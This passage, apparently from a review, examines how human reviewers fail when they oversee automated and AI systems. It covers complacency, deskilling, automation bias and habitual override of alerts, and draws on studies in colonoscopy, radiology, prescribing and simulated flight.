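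Suppose a nurse looks at an infusion pump every 20 minutes, and a fault is visible for five minutes before it harms the patient. The nurse will see one fault in four. Checking every five minutes would catch them all but would take time from other patients, who may need it more. If every 20 minutes is the best schedule overall, a nurse who follows it will still miss three-quarters of the faults. A missed fault is therefore not enough to show complacency without also knowing how often the nurse looked and how often it would have been best to look.

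*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* develops such a benchmark for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The model scores each way of dividing attention, so that researchers can compare what people did with the best they could have done. When applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that the best way of dividing attention was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify checking less. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so.

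The objection is right that a single missed error does not show complacency. But an organisation that relies on the reviewer as a safety net still has a problem, because three-quarters of the faults reach patients even when the nurse follows the ideal schedule and is blameless.

The best schedule also depends on how often the system fails, which a reviewer usually knows only from its past performance or the provider's figures. If the system gets worse, the reviewer should check more often, but a reviewer who rarely checks will be slow to notice.

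### An AI that stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors and medical students notice such a decline. The 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors) listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI gave a recommendation for every recording, and the instructions said it had been 96% accurate in validation tests.

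The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations to be less accurate with each block of ten recordings. Half of the recordings in each block were abnormal, and a pilot study had helped the researchers make the blocks about equally difficult.

| Block | AI's accuracy | Healthy hearts called abnormal | Abnormal hearts called normal | Accuracy of participants' final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
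| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 | Above 60%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 | Above 50%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 58%, below unaided accuracy |

Half of the participants classified each sound before they saw the recommendation and could then change their answer. Their first answers measured unaided accuracy, which did not decline significantly over the four blocks. From the second block on, people would have done better without the AI.

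In the first block, they would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation. They scored 81%, so they must have overridden at least one in ten of the correct recommendations. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, so their score of 58% is also the share of wrong recommendations they caught, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18 (37.5%).

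Neither a heavy workload nor the effort of checking explains this well. The participants had no competing task, they had to classify every sound anyway, and they could replay each one as often as they liked. But in the procedure Schlicker and colleagues describe, nobody told them after each answer whether it was right, so the main sign of trouble was that the AI's answers increasingly differed from what they heard. That sign could have been strong, because someone who is right three-quarters of the time without help would disagree with the AI on about three recordings in the first block and seven or eight in the last.

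The participants seem to have blamed themselves instead. Their confidence in their own first answers fell earlier than their trust in the AI, although those answers were no less accurate than before. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.40 in the first block and still 3.03 in the last, when the AI was wrong every time. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to question their own judgement rather than the system.

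Some participants had to commit to a classification of the sound before they saw the AI's recommendation, a form of cognitive forcing meant to prevent this. It did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block these participants did worse (52%) than those who saw the recommendation at the start (65%). The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. These participants had examined the case, so their individual mistakes look more like automation bias than complacency. Complacency, or something close to it, better describes their failure to notice that the AI as a whole had changed.

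Few real systems go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases, as the one in the experiment did, and a slower decline would probably be harder to notice. Real doctors are also busier than the participants. But they have more chances to catch an error, because they can examine the patient, read the notes and ask a colleague, and they may learn later that a diagnosis was wrong.

The blocks always came in the same order, which may also have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers added another sign of malfunction by pairing each sound with a picture of a different recording, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the AI's errors. They found no effect of experience, but with only 11 experienced doctors, they could easily have missed a real effect.

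### Losing the ability to check

Most of the participants in that experiment could still recognise an abnormal heart sound without help, even if they did not act on it. Bainbridge's argument implies that people could lose that ability too after years of working with a reliable system, which researchers call deskilling. Review would then be less useful even when the reviewer is paying full attention, because someone who has forgotten what an abnormal heart sounds like cannot tell whether a label is right.

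The most prominent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the centres introduced AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The comparison covers 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced and 648 in the three months after.

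According to The Hospitalist, after introducing AI, the centres randomly assigned patients to a colonoscopy with or without it. Doctors therefore could not have reserved the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would have lowered the detection rate in the rest. But patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the AI was introduced, so the patients and other conditions at the centres may have differed between the two periods.

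Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the Polish team suggested regular use of AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. This would be a lapse of attention much like complacency, except that it carries over to procedures done without AI.

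A Norwegian trial found no such effect after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and finally without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

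| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly from before the AI to after it. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better. The less experienced doctors improved while they used the AI, but most of that improvement disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and compared the last phase with the first.

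*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, but the Polish and Norwegian results could both be correct. The Polish doctors were switching between procedures with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using AI. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on. Doctors could carry a habit of searching less widely into their next unassisted procedure and then lose it, which would fit both the Polish and Norwegian results.

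But the Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had little chance to become dependent on it. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, and all of them were still gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

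Neither study followed people who had relied on automation for many years. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they could no longer do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, but the study is closer to what Bainbridge had in mind than a study of three months of colonoscopies.

People who use AI from the start of their careers may never acquire the skill. In a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, also described by Lenharo, 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learnt, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The trial covered only one short task, so it is weak evidence about effects over a career. However, the engineers who had used AI did particularly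 badly on questions that asked them to find errors in code, which is the skill they would need to review an AI's work.

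## Automation bias: following a wrong recommendation

Automation bias means giving a machine's output too much weight. It can lead reviewers to accept a wrong recommendation even when they are paying attention and could judge the case without help. The resulting errors include commission errors, in which the reviewer does the wrong thing because the system recommended it, and omission errors, in which the reviewer fails to act because the system raised no warning.

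Suppose a hospital's software marks suspected bleeds on brain scans. If it marks a harmless calcium deposit and the radiologist reports a bleed, the radiologist has made a commission error. If it marks nothing and the radiologist misses a bleed, that is an omission error, provided the radiologist would have found it without the software. People also miss bleeds without software, so researchers need to know how people perform without a system to show that it caused an error. Some of the best-known experiments lack that comparison.

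### Simulated flights

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment comparing people who worked with and without an automated aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students flew eight short simulated flights on a personal computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them.

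The aid handled 88 of the flights' 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they had no good reason to follow the aid when the gauges contradicted it.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88): average number handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
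| Aid silent (6): average number missed | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Aid wrong (6): average number of wrong instructions followed | 3.92 | No instructions |
| All 100: average number handled correctly | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. But students still did better overall with the aid than without it, because it helped on the many events it handled correctly.

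Students with the aid did little better overall than the aid alone. Someone who followed every instruction without checking would have handled 88 events correctly, and the students handled 88.7. They correctly handled between five and six of the 12 events the aid got wrong, but mishandled about five of those it got right. Students without the aid correctly handled almost all of the 12 events the aid got wrong but only 82% of the others, so the aid failed on unusually easy events. If a real system fails mostly on cases that people also find hard, its users lose less by following it.

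The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of events and 94% of its instructions were correct, but on average they put both figures at about 82%. Those who said it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. But they answered these questions after the flights, so they may have been describing how they had behaved. Experiments that vary accountability, which a later section covers, are a better test of whether feeling responsible makes people check.

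In a second experiment, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. A second person watching the same gauges did not reduce either kind of error. Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction nor training students that they must verify made a difference. Teaching them about omission and commission errors beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. A wrong instruction gives people an occasion to remember the lesson, but an omission error happens when the screen shows nothing new.

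### How people come to accept wrong advice

Skitka's results don't show what the students looked at before they acted. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, where participants supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an aid diagnosed the cause. The readings that would confirm or contradict the diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers therefore knew which readings a participant had opened before accepting a wrong diagnosis.

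They concluded that commission errors can arise in three ways:

- **Incomplete cross-checking.** The person accepts the diagnosis without opening all the readings needed to test it.
- **Discounting contrary evidence.** The person sees that the readings contradict the aid and sides with the aid anyway.
- **Looking without seeing.** The person opens the right readings but takes them in so inattentively that the contradiction does not register.

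A hospital could prevent some incomplete cross-checking by requiring radiologists to open the earlier scans before they sign a report. That rule would not address the other two problems. The hospital's computer would also record that the radiologist had opened the scans, which would look like evidence of a careful review even if the radiologist had noticed nothing.

Incomplete cross-checking seems to be the most common of the three. In two earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues describe, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from a similar aid. Most of them had not verified it properly, and only a minority of those who checked everything still made the error. This fits the view that automation bias and complacency both come largely from where people direct their attention. Participants who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were especially likely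 to skip the checks.

The form of the advice can also matter. In 2001 Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots a simulated flight in which ice formed on the wing or the tail. One aid showed where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Pilots made many more correct decisions with accurate aids than with no aid, but they did worse than with no aid when the aids were wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Wrong advice reduced performance more when the aid recommended a response than when it only located the ice.

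More automation does not always reduce checking. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people spent longer checking a system that would act unless they vetoed it than one that left the action to them. They had a fixed time in which to veto, so the extra checking may have been due more to time pressure than to who carried out the action.

### Doctors and wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from a new AI product, though the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

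| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

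The gap between the two columns also overstates the harm, because it includes the help that radiologists got from right suggestions. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma*, 45 eye doctors judged 120 photographs of the back of the eye, first without help and then, at least a week later, with an AI that was deliberately wrong on 30% of them. They answered correctly in 64% of cases when the AI was right and in 48% when it was wrong. That looks like a heavy cost, but they had also scored 48% without any help. Wrong advice seems to have done them little harm on average, and most of the gap came from the benefit of right advice. (The unaided score covers all the photographs, and the ones the AI got wrong may have been easier or harder than the rest.)

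*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study that tested for omission errors directly. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This large drop meets the requirement for an omission error, which is that readers do worse with the AI than without it. However, the study had only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

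Language models add a further difficulty because they offer a full diagnosis in confident prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or use conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

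NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the AI recommendations. Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some wrong ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Because only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large. The recommendations came from GPT-4o, which is an old model by now, but the researchers planted the errors, so the model's own accuracy hardly affects the result.

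The trial had no comparison group working without AI and none without the training, so it cannot show how far the wrong recommendations lowered physicians' performance below their unaided level, or how much worse untrained physicians would have done. It does show that physicians were still vulnerable to wrong recommendations after 20 hours of training. Qazi and colleagues have since tested a remedy, which the section on organisational measures covers.

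### When experience seems to confirm the error

In all these experiments, nobody told the doctors after each case whether they had been right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether such feedback would quickly expose a bad system, with 223 physicians in two experiments.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was unrelated to the drug's actual effect. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

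The 105 physicians in that experiment gave the drug to 89% of the "high-sensitivity" patients and 56% of the "low-sensitivity" ones. Many patients in the second group therefore missed a treatment that was equally effective for both groups. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the first and 51 for the second.

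The physicians made the classification look accurate by following the recommendation. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, because more of the first group received the drug. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients in each group, but the average physician left only about three of the 30 "high-sensitivity" patients untreated, which provided very little evidence for that comparison.

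In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Patients recovered 70% of the time with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "high-sensitivity" group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively. Overall recovery rates no longer favoured the "high-sensitivity" group, but the physicians would still have seen about 16 patients in that group take the drug and recover, compared with about eight in the other.

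Following the classification was reasonable at first, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, because the disease was unknown and the physicians had no other information about the patients. Their final ratings are harder to defend, because by then they had seen 60 outcomes. In practice, doctors would know more about the disease and the patient, but they would also wait longer for outcomes and might never learn some of them.

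### Why explanations may not help

Explanations may not help reviewers reject a wrong recommendation, because language models can write a fluent case for either a right or a wrong answer. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of explanations on 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. When the AI gave explanations, students treated it as 15.2 points more accurate than it was.

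Because the AI was right in 73% of cases, explanations still prevented more errors than they added, about 4.6 compared with about 1.3 in every 100 cases. They would do harm overall only if each added error were more than about 3.5 times as serious as each prevented one. That could be true in some jobs, and the added errors are the ones a reviewer is there to catch.

Automation bias varies with how much a person already knows. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Among laypeople, explanations from a language model raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale.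 Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence. That would account for the difference between Khanna's students and Xu's physicians. But the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before making their own judgement, particularly if it came with an explanation. The experiments by Schlicker and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues, described earlier, did not show the same benefit from judging first.

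Some explanations help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The gain was small and uneven, with 34 dermatologists improving and 20 getting worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that AI help is most useful when it is easy to check. A doctor can quickly inspect a marked region of an image, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would favour explanations that show reviewers where to look, although none of the studies above tested the idea directly.

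When reviewers must screen many uncertain cases quickly, giving them a written rationale for an AI recommendation may be worse than giving them none. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage proposals in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Some worked without AI, some saw only a recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The rationales made evaluators rely on the AI more. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the recommendations without rationales improved the evaluators' decisions.

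Most of the harm came from rejections. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that evaluators who saw a rationale for rejecting a proposal turned down substantially more of the proposals that a panel of four experts wanted to advance. The experts' opinion was the only standard of correctness, and it may be a poor one for unconventional ideas. Lane and colleagues themselves say only that rationales "may increase rejection" of promising unconventional proposals.

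### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the concept of automation bias. They argue that wrong information misleads people whoever gives it. A doctor who accepts a senior colleague's mistaken diagnosis makes the same error as one who accepts a computer's, but only the second error is called automation bias.

Much of the evidence in this section cannot show whether automation bias is specific to automation. Skitka concluded that it is, but the comparison group in the simulated flights received no advice at all. A fair test would have given those students a human assistant who made the same mistakes. The classification experiments by Vinas and colleagues also had no group that was told the classifications came from a human. They had found the same pattern in an earlier version with members of the public, which did not explicitly present the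 classification as the work of an AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that directly supports the objection. Researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran a larger experiment and got a different result. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The grade was labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system, and nothing else about its source varied. Some teachers saw work with four of five answers correct, which deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh. The others saw work with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the grade was too lenient. A list marked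 each answer as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were off from the fair grade by an average of 1.4 points if the proposal came from a colleague and 1.6 points if it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.3 points, or 22%, to this error. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the averages were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, which is not a significant difference. However, the estimate for lenient grades is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

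These results support a good part of the objection. The proposed grade was three points away from the fair grade. When teachers thought a colleague had proposed it, their own grades were still off by almost half that distance if the proposal was too harsh, and almost two-thirds if it was too lenient. Attributing the proposal to an AI added about a tenth of the distance, and only when the proposal was too harsh. Nobody graded the work without a proposal, so some of the error may have nothing to do with the advice. Still, a wrong recommendation seems to mislead people mainly because it is a recommendation, and attributing it to an AI can make the error somewhat larger.

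The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to how able teachers thought the AI was. But teachers in their study considered human graders more able than the AI for both harsh and lenient grades, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The study also asked about ability only after the teachers had graded the work. A simpler possibility is that people find an AI's harsh judgments more believable than its generous ones. The evaluators in the innovation experiment were also most easily swayed by a recommendation to reject.

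The practical problem remains despite this objection. Automation bias, as defined here, means giving an output too much weight, which can happen even if a person's advice would have had the same effect. But the objection does undermine the idea that the cure must lie in people's attitudes to machines. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought the classification was had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

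People may also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype of the person they are deciding about, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call "selective adherence" in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In one of their experiments in the Netherlands, participants showed this bias to a similar extent whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert, but Dutch civil servants in a later experiment did not show it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to the danger after a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm. The overall share of wrong recommendations that people catch can hide selective adherence. For example, a credit officer might catch most wrong recommendations to refuse credit but let through nearly all of those that fit a prejudice about the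 applicant.

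## Habitual override: rejecting good recommendations by reflex

Reviewers can also reject good recommendations by reflex. The sign of this habitual override is that they reject right and wrong recommendations at nearly the same rate. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software warns doctors when a drug may harm the patient. A doctor who dismisses 90% of the useless warnings and 30% of the useful ones is telling them apart fairly well, while a doctor who dismisses 90% of both shows no sign of telling them apart.

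A high override rate is not enough to show habitual override, because a careful doctor will also dismiss most warnings if most are useless. The careful doctor considers each warning before rejecting it, and would override fewer if the warnings improved. Alert fatigue is one cause of habitual override. Algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm known to be more accurate, is an attitude and may not affect behaviour. A doctor who dislikes the software may still read every warning, and dismissing warnings unread can be a habit even among doctors who admire the software.

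### How false alarms teach the habit

Suppose doctors write 10,000 prescriptions, of which 1% are dangerous. The software warns about 90% of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity) and gives no warning for 90% of the safe ones (its specificity).

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No warning | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 warnings are right, or about 8%. A doctor who dismisses every warning is correct about 92% of the time but misses every dangerous prescription the software caught. So few warnings are right mainly because dangerous prescriptions are rare. If 10% of prescriptions were dangerous, half of the same software's warnings would be right.

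Dismissing every warning can still be the wrong policy. It leaves 90 dangerous prescriptions in place, while obeying every warning needlessly changes 990 safe ones. Obeying every warning is better if a dangerous prescription does more than 11 times as much harm as a needless change. But the doctor notices the trouble each false warning causes right away, and may never learn which patients were harmed by a drug the software had warned about.

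In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested how people respond to alarms of different quality. In the first of four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system flagged containers as faulty, and they had no way to check whether an alarm was right. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were right. The students learned how reliable their alarms were from practice with feedback, and the researchers then told them the true figures.

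By the second half of the experiment, students whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to only about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all of theirs. In the three groups whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of their alarms.

Ignoring the alarms was a sensible choice in the two groups where most were false. Students lost as many points for responding to a false alarm as for missing a fault, they couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, and ignoring the alarms left more time for the sums. Some students responded to a few alarms, which was worse. In the group with 10% true alarms, these students responded to about 20%. Responding to a random 20% gives the right decision 74% of the time, compared with 90% for ignoring them all.

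In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm against other data, and they ignored far fewer. An improvement remained in the third experiment, where checking took more work, but adding another task in the fourth affected it. People may therefore dismiss alarms largely because they cannot tell which are true. A busy doctor is in a similar position when a drug warning omits the patient's latest kidney results.

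Many real warnings are about as unreliable as the worst in the experiment. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites estimates that 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid and that intensive-care nurses face up to 350 alarms per bed per day. It also cites figures from the security company Vectra AI showing that teams who monitor computer networks for attacks receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them and say that 83% are false.

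### Complying with warnings and relying on silence

A warning system also influences people when it is silent. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning when one appears, from reliance, which is taking no precautions as long as there is no warning.

Complying with warnings and relying on their absence depend on different probabilities. In the prescribing example, only 8% of warnings are correct, which gives a doctor little reason to comply. When there is no warning, the prescription is safe 99.9% of the time (8,910 of 8,920), which gives the doctor a strong reason to rely on the software. A doctor who dismisses every warning and never checks a prescription that raised none will miss all 100 dangerous prescriptions. Without the software, the doctor might have checked more prescriptions and caught some of the dangerous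 ones.

If the software warns more readily, it misses fewer dangers, but the extra false alarms make people less likely to act on its warnings. Making it warn less readily means each warning deserves more attention, but it is then less safe to assume there is no danger when no warning appears.

Most participants in the chemical-plant experiment treated alarms and silence differently. They seldom intervened when the system was silent, even in groups that ignored most alarms. The main exception was the group where silence was right only 41% of the time. However, Manzey and colleagues note that other studies have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms reduce only compliance with alarms or also reliance on silence.

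### How often doctors override medication warnings

In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of the warnings doctors see when they prescribe. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them. Pharmacists, doctors or other staff then judged the overrides against guidelines and patients' records, and considered between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. The results for three common types of warning were:

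| Type of warning | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |

The ranges are wide partly because hospitals use different software and researchers apply different standards. The most common reasons doctors gave were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before", which can be good reasons or just convenient menu options.

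These figures cannot show whether the overrides were habitual, because a reflexive override can still be appropriate. Suppose a doctor dismisses 90 of 100 warnings, and experts judge 80 of those overrides appropriate. If all ten warnings the doctor accepted were useful, the doctor dismissed every useless warning but only half of the useful ones. If only one of the ten was useful, the doctor dismissed 91% of the useful warnings and 90% of the useless ones, which is habitual override. The override rate and the share judged appropriate are the same in both cases, so researchers must also judge the accepted warnings to tell them apart.

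*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reported the lowest share of appropriate overrides in the review, 29.4%. The warnings concerned drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys. Prescribers who received 20 or fewer warnings in three years overrode 70% on average, while the 40 prescribers who received more overrode 90.5%. Alert fatigue would produce this pattern, but prescribers who see many warnings may also have more patients with stable kidney disease, about whom the warnings provide no new information.

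Prescribers who override warnings most often can still be right in most cases. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care prescribers who overrode interaction warnings most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks including sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28 of 382 warnings (7.3%) from 2019 and 2020 were clinically relevant. This is close to the figure in the prescribing example, but the researchers chose drugs because doctors often overrode their warnings.

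Doctors override some kinds of warning less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%. The rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024, so there was no sign of growing fatigue with the warnings.

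They also seem to have paid attention to the patient. They overrode 30% of warnings for patients who broke the drugs down very slowly and 39% for those with a milder form of the problem. They overrode 60% when the patient had already taken such a painkiller, compared with about 4% for other patients. Overriding by reflex would not produce such large differences, but the study's figures do not show whether the overrides were right.

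Recent papers still report habitual override without measuring it well. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, notes that override rates can exceed 90% and warns that overriding can become automatic, so that doctors miss true alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, also found high override rates but no consistent measure of alert fatigue. Studies can't use the override rate alone to determine whether doctors overrode alerts because they were fatigued or because the alerts were poor.

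### Algorithm aversion

People might dismiss a poor system because of its false alarms, but algorithm aversion could lead them to reject even a good one. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in a 2015 paper on their experiments. One task was to predict MBA students' performance from their admissions data. After watching a statistical model make predictions, including some mistakes, participants became less willing to let their pay depend on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a person.

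In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported an apparently opposite result, which they called algorithm appreciation. People making estimates and forecasts gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

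The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues mostly studied people who had not. People can also trust an algorithm more than a stranger's judgment but less than their own. Reviewers are usually more like Dietvorst's participants, because they see the system's mistakes and have opinions of their own.

The kind of task may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied algorithm aversion in forecasting and automation bias in diagnosis or the control of machines. Even the best method will sometimes be wrong when it forecasts human behaviour. If an algorithm correctly gives each of 100 defendants an 80% chance of attending court, about 20 will fail to appear. A judge who remembers those 20 may conclude that the algorithm is bad, although nobody could have done better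 with the same facts.

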